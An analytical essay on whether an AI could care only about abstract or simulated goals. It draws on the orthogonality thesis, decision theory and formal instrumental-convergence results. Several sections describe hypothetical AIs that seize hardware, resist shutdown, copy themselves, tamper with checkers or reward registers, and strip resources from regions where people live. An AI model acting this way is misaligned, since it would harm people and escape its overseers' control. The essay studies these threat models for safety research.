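# Can an AI have goals only about mathematics or a simulated world, and stay indifferent to the physical one?

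## Goals about mathematics and goals about the physical world

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any final goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it has since become a standard premise in arguments about the risks of advanced AI. Most of those arguments concern goals about the physical world; the stock example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. The thesis also covers an AI that wants only to solve a problem in pure mathematics, or to clear the traffic jams in a simulated city, and is indifferent to the physical world. People could still use its proof or road plan, and it might be much less dangerous than an AI with physical goals.

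That hope depends on what such a goal would be, whether the AI would seek physical resources to serve it anyway, and whether designers could give an AI the goal in the first place. Here, an *abstract goal* is a final goal about a mathematical object, a computation or a simulated world. A *physical goal* is a final goal about the state of the physical world, including the state of a computer. Computers count as physical because, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* (If Anyone Builds It), no digital realm exists apart from physical infrastructure.

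### Final goals, instrumental goals and utility functions

A final goal, or terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants only because it helps with something else. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference with a person who wants to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia because they want her to live. If the person came to believe that penicillin would kill her, they would no longer want to give it to her, but they would still want her to live. Instrumental goals depend on beliefs about cause and effect, so they change when those beliefs change.

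Decision theorists make this precise with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* separates outcomes from acts, which the agent can choose, and from states, which lie outside the agent's control but affect how things turn out. The expected utility of an act A is then

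EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does A. In the penicillin example U is 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. She has a 90% chance of living with the drug and a 30% chance without it, so the two acts have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Final goals sit in U. Penicillin appears nowhere in U; its value comes entirely from P, the agent's beliefs about what its acts bring about. Anyone who wants to predict what an agent will do therefore needs both functions.

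### The orthogonality thesis

As Bostrom states the thesis, an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit on which final goal it could have. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whether or not the ends are sensible. An artificial mind could therefore be brilliant and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate decimals of pi for ever. The thesis could still be true even if some moral facts would motivate any fully rational being, since an agent might plan very well and still lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts. Bostrom allows for a few weak constraints. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

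Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". His narrower version is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not crippling in its complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. One of his counterexamples is a mathematical goal. An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would become if it were more intelligent. (A Gödel statement is, roughly, a true sentence that a given reasoner cannot prove, so this agent's target would move away as the agent improved.)

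For the remaining goals, Armstrong's simplest argument is that if an agent has an explicit utility function, a programmer could replace that function and leave the machinery for planning and calculation unchanged. He grants that neural networks and humans have no separate utility function to replace, and he offers other arguments for them. He also argues that anyone who denies the thesis must claim that there is some goal for which a highly motivated society, with a million years and huge resources, could not design an efficient agent. In an earlier draft, also titled *General purpose intelligence*, he repeats a commentator's joke about how strong a chess program would need to become before it took up famine relief.

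Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia article edited by Yudkowsky and others, is a third statement of the thesis. It explicitly requires goals to be *tractable*, meaning that an intelligent agent could carry out the search for good actions. The weak form of the thesis is that, for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. On the strong form, that agent needs no special twist or blind spot, and its only difficulty is working out which actions serve the goal.

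The article's test is to imagine rich aliens who pay people to pursue the goal. If the aliens paid for paperclips, people would know how to begin, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do at least as well. If the aliens paid for the quantum state of the universe to have a hash of zero under SHA512, a standard function that scrambles data into a short code, nobody would know where to start. Nobody could earn the money for making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Armstrong remarks that an agent can *have* a logically impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of classical logic. The two positions are compatible because an agent can have a goal it can't achieve.

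The same test works for mathematics. Proving a conjecture is equally hard for a mathematician who wants prize money and one who loves the problem, because both face the same search. The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that either could prove a conjecture that is beyond them both.

### What the thesis leaves open

A companion claim, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as resources and survival. Bostrom applies it to the pi calculator, which he says would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources.

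The orthogonality thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom notes that it does not make any particular goal easy to instil in practice, and Armstrong sees its relevance to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers slide from "almost any pairing is possible" to "intelligence and motives are unrelated in practice", although the papers by Bostrom and Armstrong support only the first claim. That seems right, and it applies to hopeful conclusions too. An AI that cares only about number theory may be possible even if no real training process would produce one.

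Proponents of the orthogonality thesis disagree about what goals training would produce. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, than one with human-like values. *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that every method of growing AIs favours some preferences over others. They think gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's neural networks through many small adjustments, favours complex and unintended preferences. If they are right, a simple mathematical goal is among the harder ones to instil.

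*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This claim about how evolved minds developed could bear on which AIs people will build, but it does not show that a designed mind with an odd goal is impossible. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that AIs sometimes learn a goal other than the intended one, as when a game-playing agent comes to value collecting keys over opening the chests that earn points. However, it finds little reason to expect such errors to grow to a catastrophic scale. The orthogonality thesis could be true whether or not they do.

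The thesis also does not settle what an agent with a given goal will do. That depends on the agent's options and its beliefs about the effects of its acts, so two agents with the same final goal can act differently. Showing that an AI could have an abstract goal therefore does not show that it would leave the world's computers alone.

### Mathematical form and mathematical object

The phrase "an AI with a mathematical goal" is ambiguous, because every utility function is a piece of mathematics. Whether a goal is abstract depends on what it is about, regardless of the notation used to express it. A utility function that counts paperclips is a formula, but it is about physical objects. Arbital's hash example uses a cryptographic function in its definition, but it is about the quantum state of the universe. The wish that there be no largest prime number can be stated in plain English, yet no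 physical event can affect whether it is fulfilled.

Bostrom's agent that wants to calculate the decimals of pi is a less obvious case. The digits are a mathematical object that nobody can change, but the agent prefers a future in which machines have calculated more of them. Calculation is a physical process that takes time and energy, so this is a physical goal on the definitions above. Bostrom's conclusion that the agent would want resources therefore does not show what an agent with an abstract goal would want.

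### Four readings of "prove this conjecture"

Ordinary instructions have the same ambiguity. Suppose a designer wants an AI whose final goal is to prove a certain conjecture. That description fits at least four goals.

On the *fact reading*, the agent wants the conjecture to be true. Its utility function returns 1 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. The truth of the conjecture is outside the agent's control (a state, in the vocabulary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so every act has the same expected utility, including searching for a proof. The search may raise or lower the agent's confidence, but the average of its possible later confidences, weighted by their probabilities, equals its confidence now. Such a goal is *decoupled*, meaning that it gives the agent no reason to influence the physical world, but it also gives the agent no reason to look for a proof.

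On the *program reading*, the goal concerns what a fixed program does or outputs within a fixed computing budget, such as whether a certain proof search, cut off after a trillion steps, outputs a valid proof. The answer is a mathematical fact, so it doesn't depend on the hardware. A faster machine only reaches the trillionth step sooner, and a machine with corrupted memory is no longer running that program. The agent still has something to decide if its own reasoning is part of the program, because the output then depends on how well it uses its steps. Proposals to confine an AI's interests to a *toy world*, a small simulated world in which designers set it to work, rely on a goal of this type.

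By the instruction, most people would probably mean the *achievement reading*, in which the agent wants to actually find a proof, using whatever hardware that takes. The proof is about mathematics, but finding it is a physical event, and more or better machines can make it more likely.

On the *score reading*, the agent wants the checker, or the reward signal used in training, to report success. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a cynical philosopher insists that a mother who helps her son really wants only to *believe* that he is well. Yudkowsky replies that she must imagine her son alive in order to plan for it, but she steers towards a future in which he is alive, not one in which she merely has the comforting thought. Similarly, wanting a proof differs from wanting a checker to report one, because the checker could report a proof that doesn't exist. Some designs may be limited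 to the second kind of goal. Arbital's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal.

### A running example

Suppose the agent is sure that a proof exists but does not yet have one, and that a search with computing power c finds one with probability 1 − e^(−c). The formula assumes that every small increment of computing has the same chance of finding a proof, given that all the earlier ones failed; e^(−c) is the chance that they all fail. Real proof searches are surely less regular. The agent succeeds 63% of the time with c = 1 and 95% of the time with c = 3.

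The agent can search with the hardware it has (c = 1), triple the hardware first, or keep the hardware as it is and alter the checker so that it reports success whatever it receives. Assume that none of these options takes any effort and that the alteration is certain to work. The table shows the agent's chance of getting what it wants.

| Reading | What the agent wants | Search at c = 1 | Search at c = 3 | Alter the checker |
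|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The conjecture to be true | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Program | A fixed program with budget c = 1 to output a proof | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Achievement | To find a proof, on any hardware | 63% | 95% | 63% |
| Score | The checker to report success | 63% | 95% | 100% |

Tripling the hardware adds 32 percentage points under the achievement reading and nothing under the fact or program readings. If the agent were less confident of the conjecture, the figure in the fact row would be lower but still the same in all three columns. The 63% in the program row reflects the agent's uncertainty about an output that changing the hardware cannot affect. Under the score reading, altering the checker beats both honest searches, and would do so at any success rate above 95%.

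The table assumes that each agent really has the goal in its row and understands its own situation correctly. Later sections test both assumptions for each row.

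## The case that an AI can care only about an abstract world

Alex Mennen, a contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, has argued that an AI could be indifferent to the physical world if it cared only about an abstract one. Mennen imagines an AI trying to achieve some result in a toy world, such as less traffic in a simulated city, and describes it in two ways. In physical terms, the AI is a program on a computer, trying to put the computer that runs the city into a certain state. In abstract terms, it is a computational process trying to achieve a result in another computational process, the city.

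The two descriptions predict the same behaviour as long as the AI only tests road plans, but different behaviour once it can affect the hardware. Suppose it could overwrite the part of memory that stores the average delay. This could count as success on the physical description, much as altering the checker does under the score reading, but it would achieve nothing on the abstract description, because the computer would have stopped simulating that city correctly. Mennen draws the same contrast for computing power. An AI that fits the physical description might hack into other computers to get more of it, while one that fits the abstract description would have no reason to, since nothing that happens on physical computers can change the idealised city it cares about.

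Mennen concludes that AIs that care only about an abstract world seem generally safer, and that steering development towards them could help delay dangerous AI. Such an AI could still do useful engineering. Its designers would give the simulated world physics and materials close enough to ours that designs that worked there should also work here, then build the AI's designs in reality. If one failed, they would look for the difference in physics that explained the failure, correct the simulation and try again. They would need further precautions against designs that contain agents. Mennen accepts that such an AI could not work out how to stop other people from building dangerous AI, because that problem is about the real world.

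The engineering tasks could include designing better AIs. The AI would then design a more capable successor because that was its task, rather than as a means to something else, and people could inspect the successor before deciding whether to run it. Mennen sees this as a possible route to a controlled intelligence explosion. This route would require a formal definition of "cares only about the toy world", so that the AI could design its successors to meet it.

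### Why would it not want more computing power?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that, even under the abstract description, the AI would still have a motive to seize hardware. Even if it cannot change the abstract city, it would probably do better by using extra computing power for its own thinking. Shah argued that to prevent this, the AI would have to want the result of running *itself* on the virtual world, unmodified and with no extra computing power. Shah thought that would be very hard to achieve.

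Let W(p) be the traffic score of the simulated city under road plan p, with higher scores better. W is a mathematical function, so more hardware can't change its values, but it can change which plan the AI finds. Let p₀ be the plan that the AI's original program outputs within its original computing limit, and p₁ the plan it would find with more computing power. If W(p₁) is higher than W(p₀), an AI that wants to find the best plan it can has a reason to get the extra power. Shah's objection relies on this achievement reading of the goal.

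Mennen replied that the AI is part of the abstract structure too. On this view, our world has no causal influence on either the AI or the toy world, and people only simulate both and watch. If the AI manipulated people into simulating a similar AI with more computing power, it would gain influence over *their simulation* of the toy world, but not over the abstract toy world, where the original AI still has its original budget. Mennen's AI therefore cares about W(p₀), and extra hardware only produces p₁. This is the program reading, with the AI's own reasoning included in the fixed program.

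Shah found this picture fatalistic and hard to reconcile with an agent that has preferences. If p₀ is whatever a fixed program outputs, then W(p₀) has always been one particular number. In effect, Shah's objection is that the program reading reduces to the fact reading, so the agent is just as idle under both.

Mennen tried again with a fuller example. Among all the abstract mathematical structures is a small world with physics quite like ours, where an AI running on idealised hardware is trying to arrange the rest of that world in some way. People simulate the whole structure so that they can copy what the AI does. The AI could try to manipulate these people, and its physical copy might even gain more hardware. But the abstract structure contains neither the people nor any outside hardware, so within it the attempt would only waste computing steps. A competent AI would discard the idea,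 and so would an accurate simulation of it. Shah said that this was clearer, but was unsure what beliefs it had changed.

Mennen's reply answers the question about motive if the AI has the beliefs Mennen assumes. Vanessa Kosoy doubts that it would, because a capable AI might discover the physical computer while looking for good models of the toy world. The reply doesn't address Shah's complaint that such a goal would be hard to instil.

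Shah also doubted that people could build a virtual world similar enough to ours for its solutions to transfer. Human designers apply many common-sense constraints that are hard to put into words, and a virtual world would not include these by default. Mennen agreed that this would limit the scheme, but thought that people already have the explicit physics needed for many engineering tasks. This answers only part of the objection, because a simulated city with perfect physics could still reward a plan that runs a motorway through a school if its designers had left schools out of the simulation.

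### "Platonic" goals

The pseudonymous forum author quila draws a similar line using the word "Platonic". An AI is Platonic in quila's sense if it has no goals, or if its goals concern only what to do in isolation, such as "in isolation from any world, (try to) output A". An AI with any goal about the physical world isn't Platonic, even if the goal is only to get A into the memory of the computer producing its output. quila considers physical goals dangerous because an AI that couldn't determine A could best achieve such a goal by pursuing the usual instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, whereas an AI with the isolated goal would gain nothing by doing so.

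A can be the true answer to a question, a proof of a conjecture, or the most common next symbol in some world before the AI existed in it. The last resembles the prediction task used to train language models. The AI presumably must not exist yet because it could otherwise make its predictions come true by influencing what people write. Under quila's distinction, a proof can be either the output of an isolated program or the desired contents of a physical memory.

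quila is looking for safety, so an AI with no goals is as acceptable in this scheme as one with an isolated goal. The AI with an isolated goal is much more useful, though, because only it has a reason to work on the problem. quila presents the category as a solution to *outer alignment*, the problem of specifying a suitable goal, but has not yet written up the reasons for thinking training could reach it more easily than other goals.

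quila also offers a more intuitive paraphrase, in which the AI tries to be the kind of program that would output A in isolation. quila relegates this to a footnote because it confuses people, who ask how a program can try to be a certain kind of program when it is already settled what kind it is. Shah's charge of fatalism raises the same difficulty.

### Can a mathematical fact be a goal?

A more basic objection is that mathematical facts cannot be goals. In an online debate about whether advanced AIs would develop drives such as self-preservation, one participant argued that a goal has to be an event that a system can bring about, which rules out both "2+2=4" and "2+2=5". On this view, a system's goals are the outcomes it tends to produce, whatever it may "have in mind".

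Another participant answered that volcanoes and protons would then have goals too, and proposed a test. Two machines paint everything blue. Someone installs a button that alters human brains so that everything looks blue to people. One machine presses the button and stops painting, while the other ignores it and keeps painting. If, across many different changes to its situation, the first machine always adjusts its behaviour to make things look blue to people, it is reasonable to say that it has a goal. The case that the second machine has one is weaker.

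The fact reading fails this test because an AI that wants a conjecture to be true would behave exactly the same if it wanted the conjecture to be false, so the goal explains none of its behavior. The program reading passes, since the AI would change its road plan if a designer changed the simulated city, and would have no reason to accept if the designer offered it more hardware. The objection still needs an answer, because the output of a fixed program is also a mathematical fact, and it is unclear how an agent could bring that about.

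### Choosing the output of a program

Several related decision theories offer an answer, including updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all the AI's memories and sensory data and returns an output. If S returns Y instead of Z, the most immediate consequence is that every program that calls S with input X receives Y. The choice also affects programs that never call S but contain another algorithm that always gives the same outputs as S. An agent with preferences about how certain programs run can therefore satisfy them by choosing its own output.

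Dai's agent has a list of programs that it cares about and a utility function U over their execution histories E₁, E₂ and so on. It returns the output Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · U(E₁, E₂, …)

where the sum runs over the possible histories and P_Y is their probability if S returns Y. This is an expected utility, with outputs in the place of acts and execution histories in the place of outcomes. The physical universe can be one more program on the list, but it need not be there, since Dai allows for direct preferences about mathematical structures that have no physical existence. Mennen's AI would be an agent whose list contains the toy world and leaves physics out.

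Yudkowsky, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), boils his own version down to choosing as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, develop the idea more formally and compare it with causal decision theory, one of the two standard accounts of rational choice. With V for the utility of the outcome and x for the agent's observations, the two theories choose the action a that maximises

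- causal: E(V | do(Act = a), x)
- functional: E(V | do(F(x) = a))

Here E is the expected value, Act is the agent's physical act and F is the function the agent's decision procedure computes. The "do" means that the agent imagines setting a variable to a value, updates everything that depends on it and holds the rest fixed. Causal decision theory counts only the physical effects of the act as depending on it, while functional decision theory also counts things that depend logically on F.

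Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate logical dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both give 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, and neither affects the other, but both outputs depend on the same function. In the same way, Mennen's abstract AI and its physical copy compute the same function, so one choice determines both outputs. Similarly, in *notes on can you control the past*, Soares doesn't think that he personally can control the past, but he thinks that his decision procedure can control the future ahead of each of its instances.

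The difference between these theories matters for the program reading. No physical act can cause a mathematical fact, so an agent that strictly followed causal decision theory and cared only about a fixed program's output would rate all its acts equally. It would be as idle as an agent with a goal on the fact reading. Mennen's proposal therefore needs an AI with a suitable decision theory as well as a suitable goal.

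### A worked case

Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) reduces the idea to two short programs. One, `agent()`, returns a number that stands for an action. The other, `world()`, calls `agent()` and returns a utility. Neither takes any input, and `agent()` has access to the source code of both. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "`agent()` = a implies `world()` = u". It then returns the action with the highest u it has found.

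Slepnev's own example is a well-known puzzle about predicting choices, but the method also works for a toy city. Suppose that the agent can return 1 (build a bypass), 2 (widen the main road) or 3 (a message urging the spectators to add hardware). The code of `world()` returns a traffic score of 100 for the bypass, 60 for the wider road and 0 for anything that is not a road plan. The agent finds three proofs:

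- `agent()` = 1 implies `world()` = 100
- `agent()` = 2 implies `world()` = 60
- `agent()` = 3 implies `world()` = 0

It returns 1, and `world()` returns 100. The message might well have persuaded the spectators, but they are not part of `world()`, so the agent has no reason to send it. An agent that cared about the score on the spectators' screen might send the message if it expected extra hardware to raise that score.

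The agent returns 1, so it is logically impossible for the same program to return 2, and in standard logic an impossible premise implies anything. But as long as the rules of proof are consistent, the agent can't find a proof that `agent()` = 2 implies `world()` = 1,000. If it found one, 1,000 would be the highest utility on its list, so it would return 2. The premise would then be true, and `world()` would have to return 1,000, but its code returns 60.

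Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) addresses the charge of fatalism. The code of a program without inputs fully determines its output, so the agent seems to have nothing left to decide. Nesov answers that the agent usually cannot work out the output or its own decision in advance, but it can make a statement about its decision true by deciding that way. When the agent in the toy city makes "`agent()` = 1" true, it also makes "`world()` = 100" true. Fatalism would be justified if `world()` returned 100 whatever the agent computed, but the city would score 60 with a worse planner in the agent's place.

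In another online exchange, Nesov claimed that people can care about and control mathematical structures that have nothing to do with the real world. A sceptic objected to calling this control. Whether the number of one's open eyes is odd or even depends on the person, but the sceptic would speak of control only if something physical, such as a light, responded to it. Nesov replied that decision theory uses "control" to present the consequences of possible decisions for preferences to evaluate, and that these consequences can include abstractions. The sceptic also pointed out that there are infinitely many abstract functions of any person, and asked why anyone should care about one of them. That is a fair question to ask a human being, but it matters less for a designed AI because, according to the orthogonality thesis, an agent does not need a good reason for its final goal.

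### Does this rescue the program reading?

This doesn't support the fact reading, because Dai limits an agent's influence to the parts of mathematics that logically depend on its decisions. Those parts include the output of a program that contains the agent's own reasoning, but not "2+2=4" or the truth of a conjecture. The objection therefore applies to "2+2=4" but not to "this program, with me in it, outputs a good road plan".

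The rescue has a theoretical problem, which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). To weigh its options, an agent that follows functional decision theory must suppose that its decision function returns something other than what it really returns, which is mathematically false. Mathematicians also suppose falsehoods in proofs by contradiction, but there anything follows from them, including that a box contains a round square. Schwarz also doubts that the agent's beliefs would still obey the laws of probability, since it would remain certain of the basic arithmetic that rules the supposition out. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their theory's main drawback is the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning. They regard the problem as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if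 an unproved conjecture were false.

Proof search avoids the problem for an agent that can prove everything it needs, but most agents would have to rely on probabilities. A commenter on Slepnev's essay showed how that can go wrong. Suppose the agent in the toy city is 99% sure that `agent()` = 1 implies `world()` = 1, and equally sure that `agent()` = 2 implies `world()` = 60. It returns 2 and scores 60 when it could have scored 100. Both beliefs turn out to be true, but the first is true only because the agent doesn't return 1. An agent could therefore choose badly even if all its beliefs of this kind were true.

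A simple toy world doesn't need this machinery. The designer can treat the road plan as an ordinary input p and have the AI compare the values of W(p). W(1) = 100 and W(2) = 60 are both true whichever plan the AI picks, so it never has to suppose anything impossible. When another commenter asked what the proof search adds to this method, Slepnev replied "Admittedly, not much", except where the world contains a second program that provably gives the same answer as the AI. The machinery becomes necessary when the toy world contains copies or predictions of the AI, or when the AI's own reasoning is part of what it evaluates, as in Mennen's picture.

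Schwarz also objects that functional decision theory gives people insane advice. Under the theory, someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. This is a serious objection to the theory as an account of rational choice, but Mennen's proposal doesn't depend on that account. A designer can build an AI that evaluates its outputs by their logical consequences without believing that everyone should choose that way, and can leave blackmailers out of the simulated city.

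The program reading is therefore a coherent goal. It gives the AI a reason to plan as well as it can within its budget and no reason to increase the budget. People who want better road plans can start again with a larger budget, so they still make the decision about hardware. Giving an AI this goal is a separate problem. Dai's agent has its list of programs written in its code, so a programmer could leave physics off the list. Shah's doubt about making an AI want the result of its own unmodified program applies more strongly to a trained neural network, because nobody writes the list.

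## The case that hard goals lead back to physical resources

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, imagined an AI whose task was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The AI might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report the example in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and it challenges the idea that a mathematical goal must be harmless. An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This shows that the problem didn't need a planet's worth of hardware, but it doesn't show what an agent would do if it wanted a proof above all else and didn't yet have one.

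*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) explains the reasoning under the achievement reading of the goal, in which the AI looks for the plan with the highest probability of proving the conjecture. Letting people use resources for other purposes would lower that probability, so the best plan leaves them with nothing. The AI bears them no ill will and may correctly predict that they would object.

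### From a chess robot to a superintelligence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned the idea into a general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies they will show unless designers explicitly counteract them. These include improving themselves, protecting their utility functions, avoiding destruction and acquiring resources.

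Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, is a robot that plays chess. He defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. The robot will resist being turned off because it would then play no more chess. It will also try to break into other machines and copy itself. More space, time, matter and free energy would help with almost any goal, and the robot has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

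Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives a later, explicitly conditional version of the argument. If an agent's goal is to play good chess, and if more resources help it play better, then it should try to get more resources. The argument therefore applies to an abstract goal only if more resources would help the agent achieve it.

In the talk, Omohundro also warns about how designers word a goal. The robot will have a register that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can increase the number without playing any chess. He recommends defining the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. A goal of winning real games removes the motive to tamper with the register, but leaves the motive to acquire resources, because winning real games also takes hardware.

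*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, rejects the chess example. It argues that people define the space a chess program searches, and that the program's goal has no meaning outside that space. Extra computing power therefore couldn't, by definition, lead the program to steal resources or torture grandmasters. The post accepts that a program might well use such tactics if its search space included actions away from the board. For example, people who taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants shouldn't be surprised if it killed its opponent.

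The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two arguments are about different kinds of system. An ordinary chess program compares legal moves, so it can't choose to steal a computer. Omohundro is writing about systems that choose among actions in the world. The blog post gives a good reason not to fear a chess program, but that reason doesn't apply to an AI that can write code, use the internet or ask people for help, even if its only goal is to prove a theorem.

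Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence without competitors would want only enough computing resources to run its mind and perhaps some virtual reality. The hope that an AI with abstract goals would be indifferent to the physical world is very similar. He gives two reasons. First, with mature technology, an agent could convert matter and energy into almost anything it had a use for, including faster thinking, more simulated lives, backups and defences. Second, getting more resources would take so little effort that even a marginal benefit could justify it. By building and launching one self-replicating space probe, the agent could gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe, provided nobody else lived there.

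Bostrom applies this argument to an agent that cares only about one small volume of space, such as its home planet. It could still use resources from elsewhere to calculate better ways of arranging that volume and to defend it. The same would be true if the volume were the memory of a computer running a simulated city. If an AI's goal were for that memory to hold a low value for average delay, the goal would be physical, and the AI could use most of a galaxy to protect a few memory chips. Bostrom allows that an agent without the necessary technology, or one with equally powerful competitors, may find that expansion isn't worthwhile.

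Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website If Anyone Builds It that an AI whose final interests are all digital could still use matter and energy to make more computer hardware, cool it and launch probes to collect more resources. Humans also use much more of the world than they value for its own sake. Evolution didn't give them any special interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig giant mines because they want things made of metal. They don't eat silage, which is fermented grass, but they make a lot of it to feed to cattle.

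These analogies show that an agent can have strong reasons to acquire things it doesn't care about for their own sake. But people make silage only because it affects the supply of beef and milk. The analogy carries over to a digital goal only if hardware affects whether the goal is fulfilled. Mennen's reply on computing power was that hardware has no such effect when an AI's goal is about an abstract world.

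### A mathematical model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the argument into mathematical form. Their universe consists of n separate regions, each of which is in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions need resources, and some produce new ones. "Resources" covers energy and matter but also technology, since a new machine can make further actions possible. The agent's utility is a sum over the final states of the regions,

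U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

and the agent follows whichever feasible plan makes this sum largest. What it does in one region can affect another only by changing its stock of resources.

The theorems use four definitions:

- The agent is *indifferent* to a region if that region adds the same amount to U whatever state it is in.
- A *null action* produces no new resources.
- A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that uses up no resources overall and produces some new ones. The intended example is building solar panels, which costs energy at first but later pays it back.
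- A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it borrows only resources that the plan doesn't need there.

Theorem 1 shows that an agent might act in a region it is indifferent to. If the region offers a cheap lunch compatible with one of the agent's best plans, adding the cheap lunch to that plan gives an equally good plan, so at least one best plan includes a non-null action there.

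Theorem 2 concerns an agent that is indifferent to one region. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without additional resources. If a compatible cheap lunch would supply the resources for a plan b in those regions, and U(b) is greater than u, then every best plan includes a non-null action in the region to which the agent is indifferent.

To prove this, let k be the constant amount that the region adds to the agent's utility. If the agent takes the cheap lunch and uses the proceeds to carry out b, its total utility is U(b) + k. Under any plan with only null actions in the region, the agent gets no new resources from there, so the other regions can give it at most u, and its total is at most u + k. This is less than U(b) + k, so the plan isn't one of the best.

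Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of the region. The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds if U(b) is greater than u + Δ, because the agent then gains more elsewhere than it could lose in the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the theorems aren't mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are mainly useful for making the argument's assumptions explicit.

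### The Bit Universe

The same paper includes a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is a weighted sum of the number of 1s in each region.

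Suppose the agent has no energy and values a region of ten 0s, with a weight of 1. If it can use only that region, it does best by burning five cells and using the energy to change the other five into 1s. If it burned only four, it would have enough energy for only four changes, and if it burned six, it would have only four cells left to change. Now add a second region with ten cells that the agent doesn't care about. It burns those ten cells and uses the energy to change all ten 0s in the first region into 1s. In the notation of Theorem 2, u is 5 and U(b) is 10.

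Suppose instead that the agent cares about the second region, which consists of ten cells, each containing a 1 and weighted w. If it burns them all, it gains 5 in the first region and loses 10w in the second, so Theorem 3 guarantees that it will interfere when w is below 0.5. When w is above 0.5, it leaves the second region alone, but only because those cells already have the value it prefers. If they were 0s, it would burn or change at least nine of them.

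Benson-Tilsen and Soares suppose that people live in the second region. Human preferences about the region are complicated, and the agent's preferences are unlikely to match them. An agent that doesn't care about the region strips it for energy, and one that does care rearranges it.

They use the model to answer several more optimistic writers. One suggestion is that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. They reply that having more energy elsewhere is no reason to leave the Earth's energy unused, unless taking it would use more resources than it provides. They estimate that a square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on it store around a hundred million joules. Another suggestion is that machines would prefer to trade and cooperate. In the model, they do so only while this brings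 in more than taking the resources by force.

### Which readings satisfy the condition?

The result requires U(b) to be greater than u, which means that extra resources allow a strictly better outcome. The four readings of "prove this conjecture" differ in whether they meet this condition.

| Reading | Do extra resources allow a better outcome? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | No | The conjecture is true or false whatever the agent does |
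| Program | No | The program and its computing budget are fixed |
| Achievement | Yes, unless success is already certain | More computing makes a proof more likely |
| Score | Usually | More resources can raise the score or protect it |

Theorem 2 applies to an agent whose goal has the achievement reading if the agent can get extra hardware without using up resources it needs for the search.

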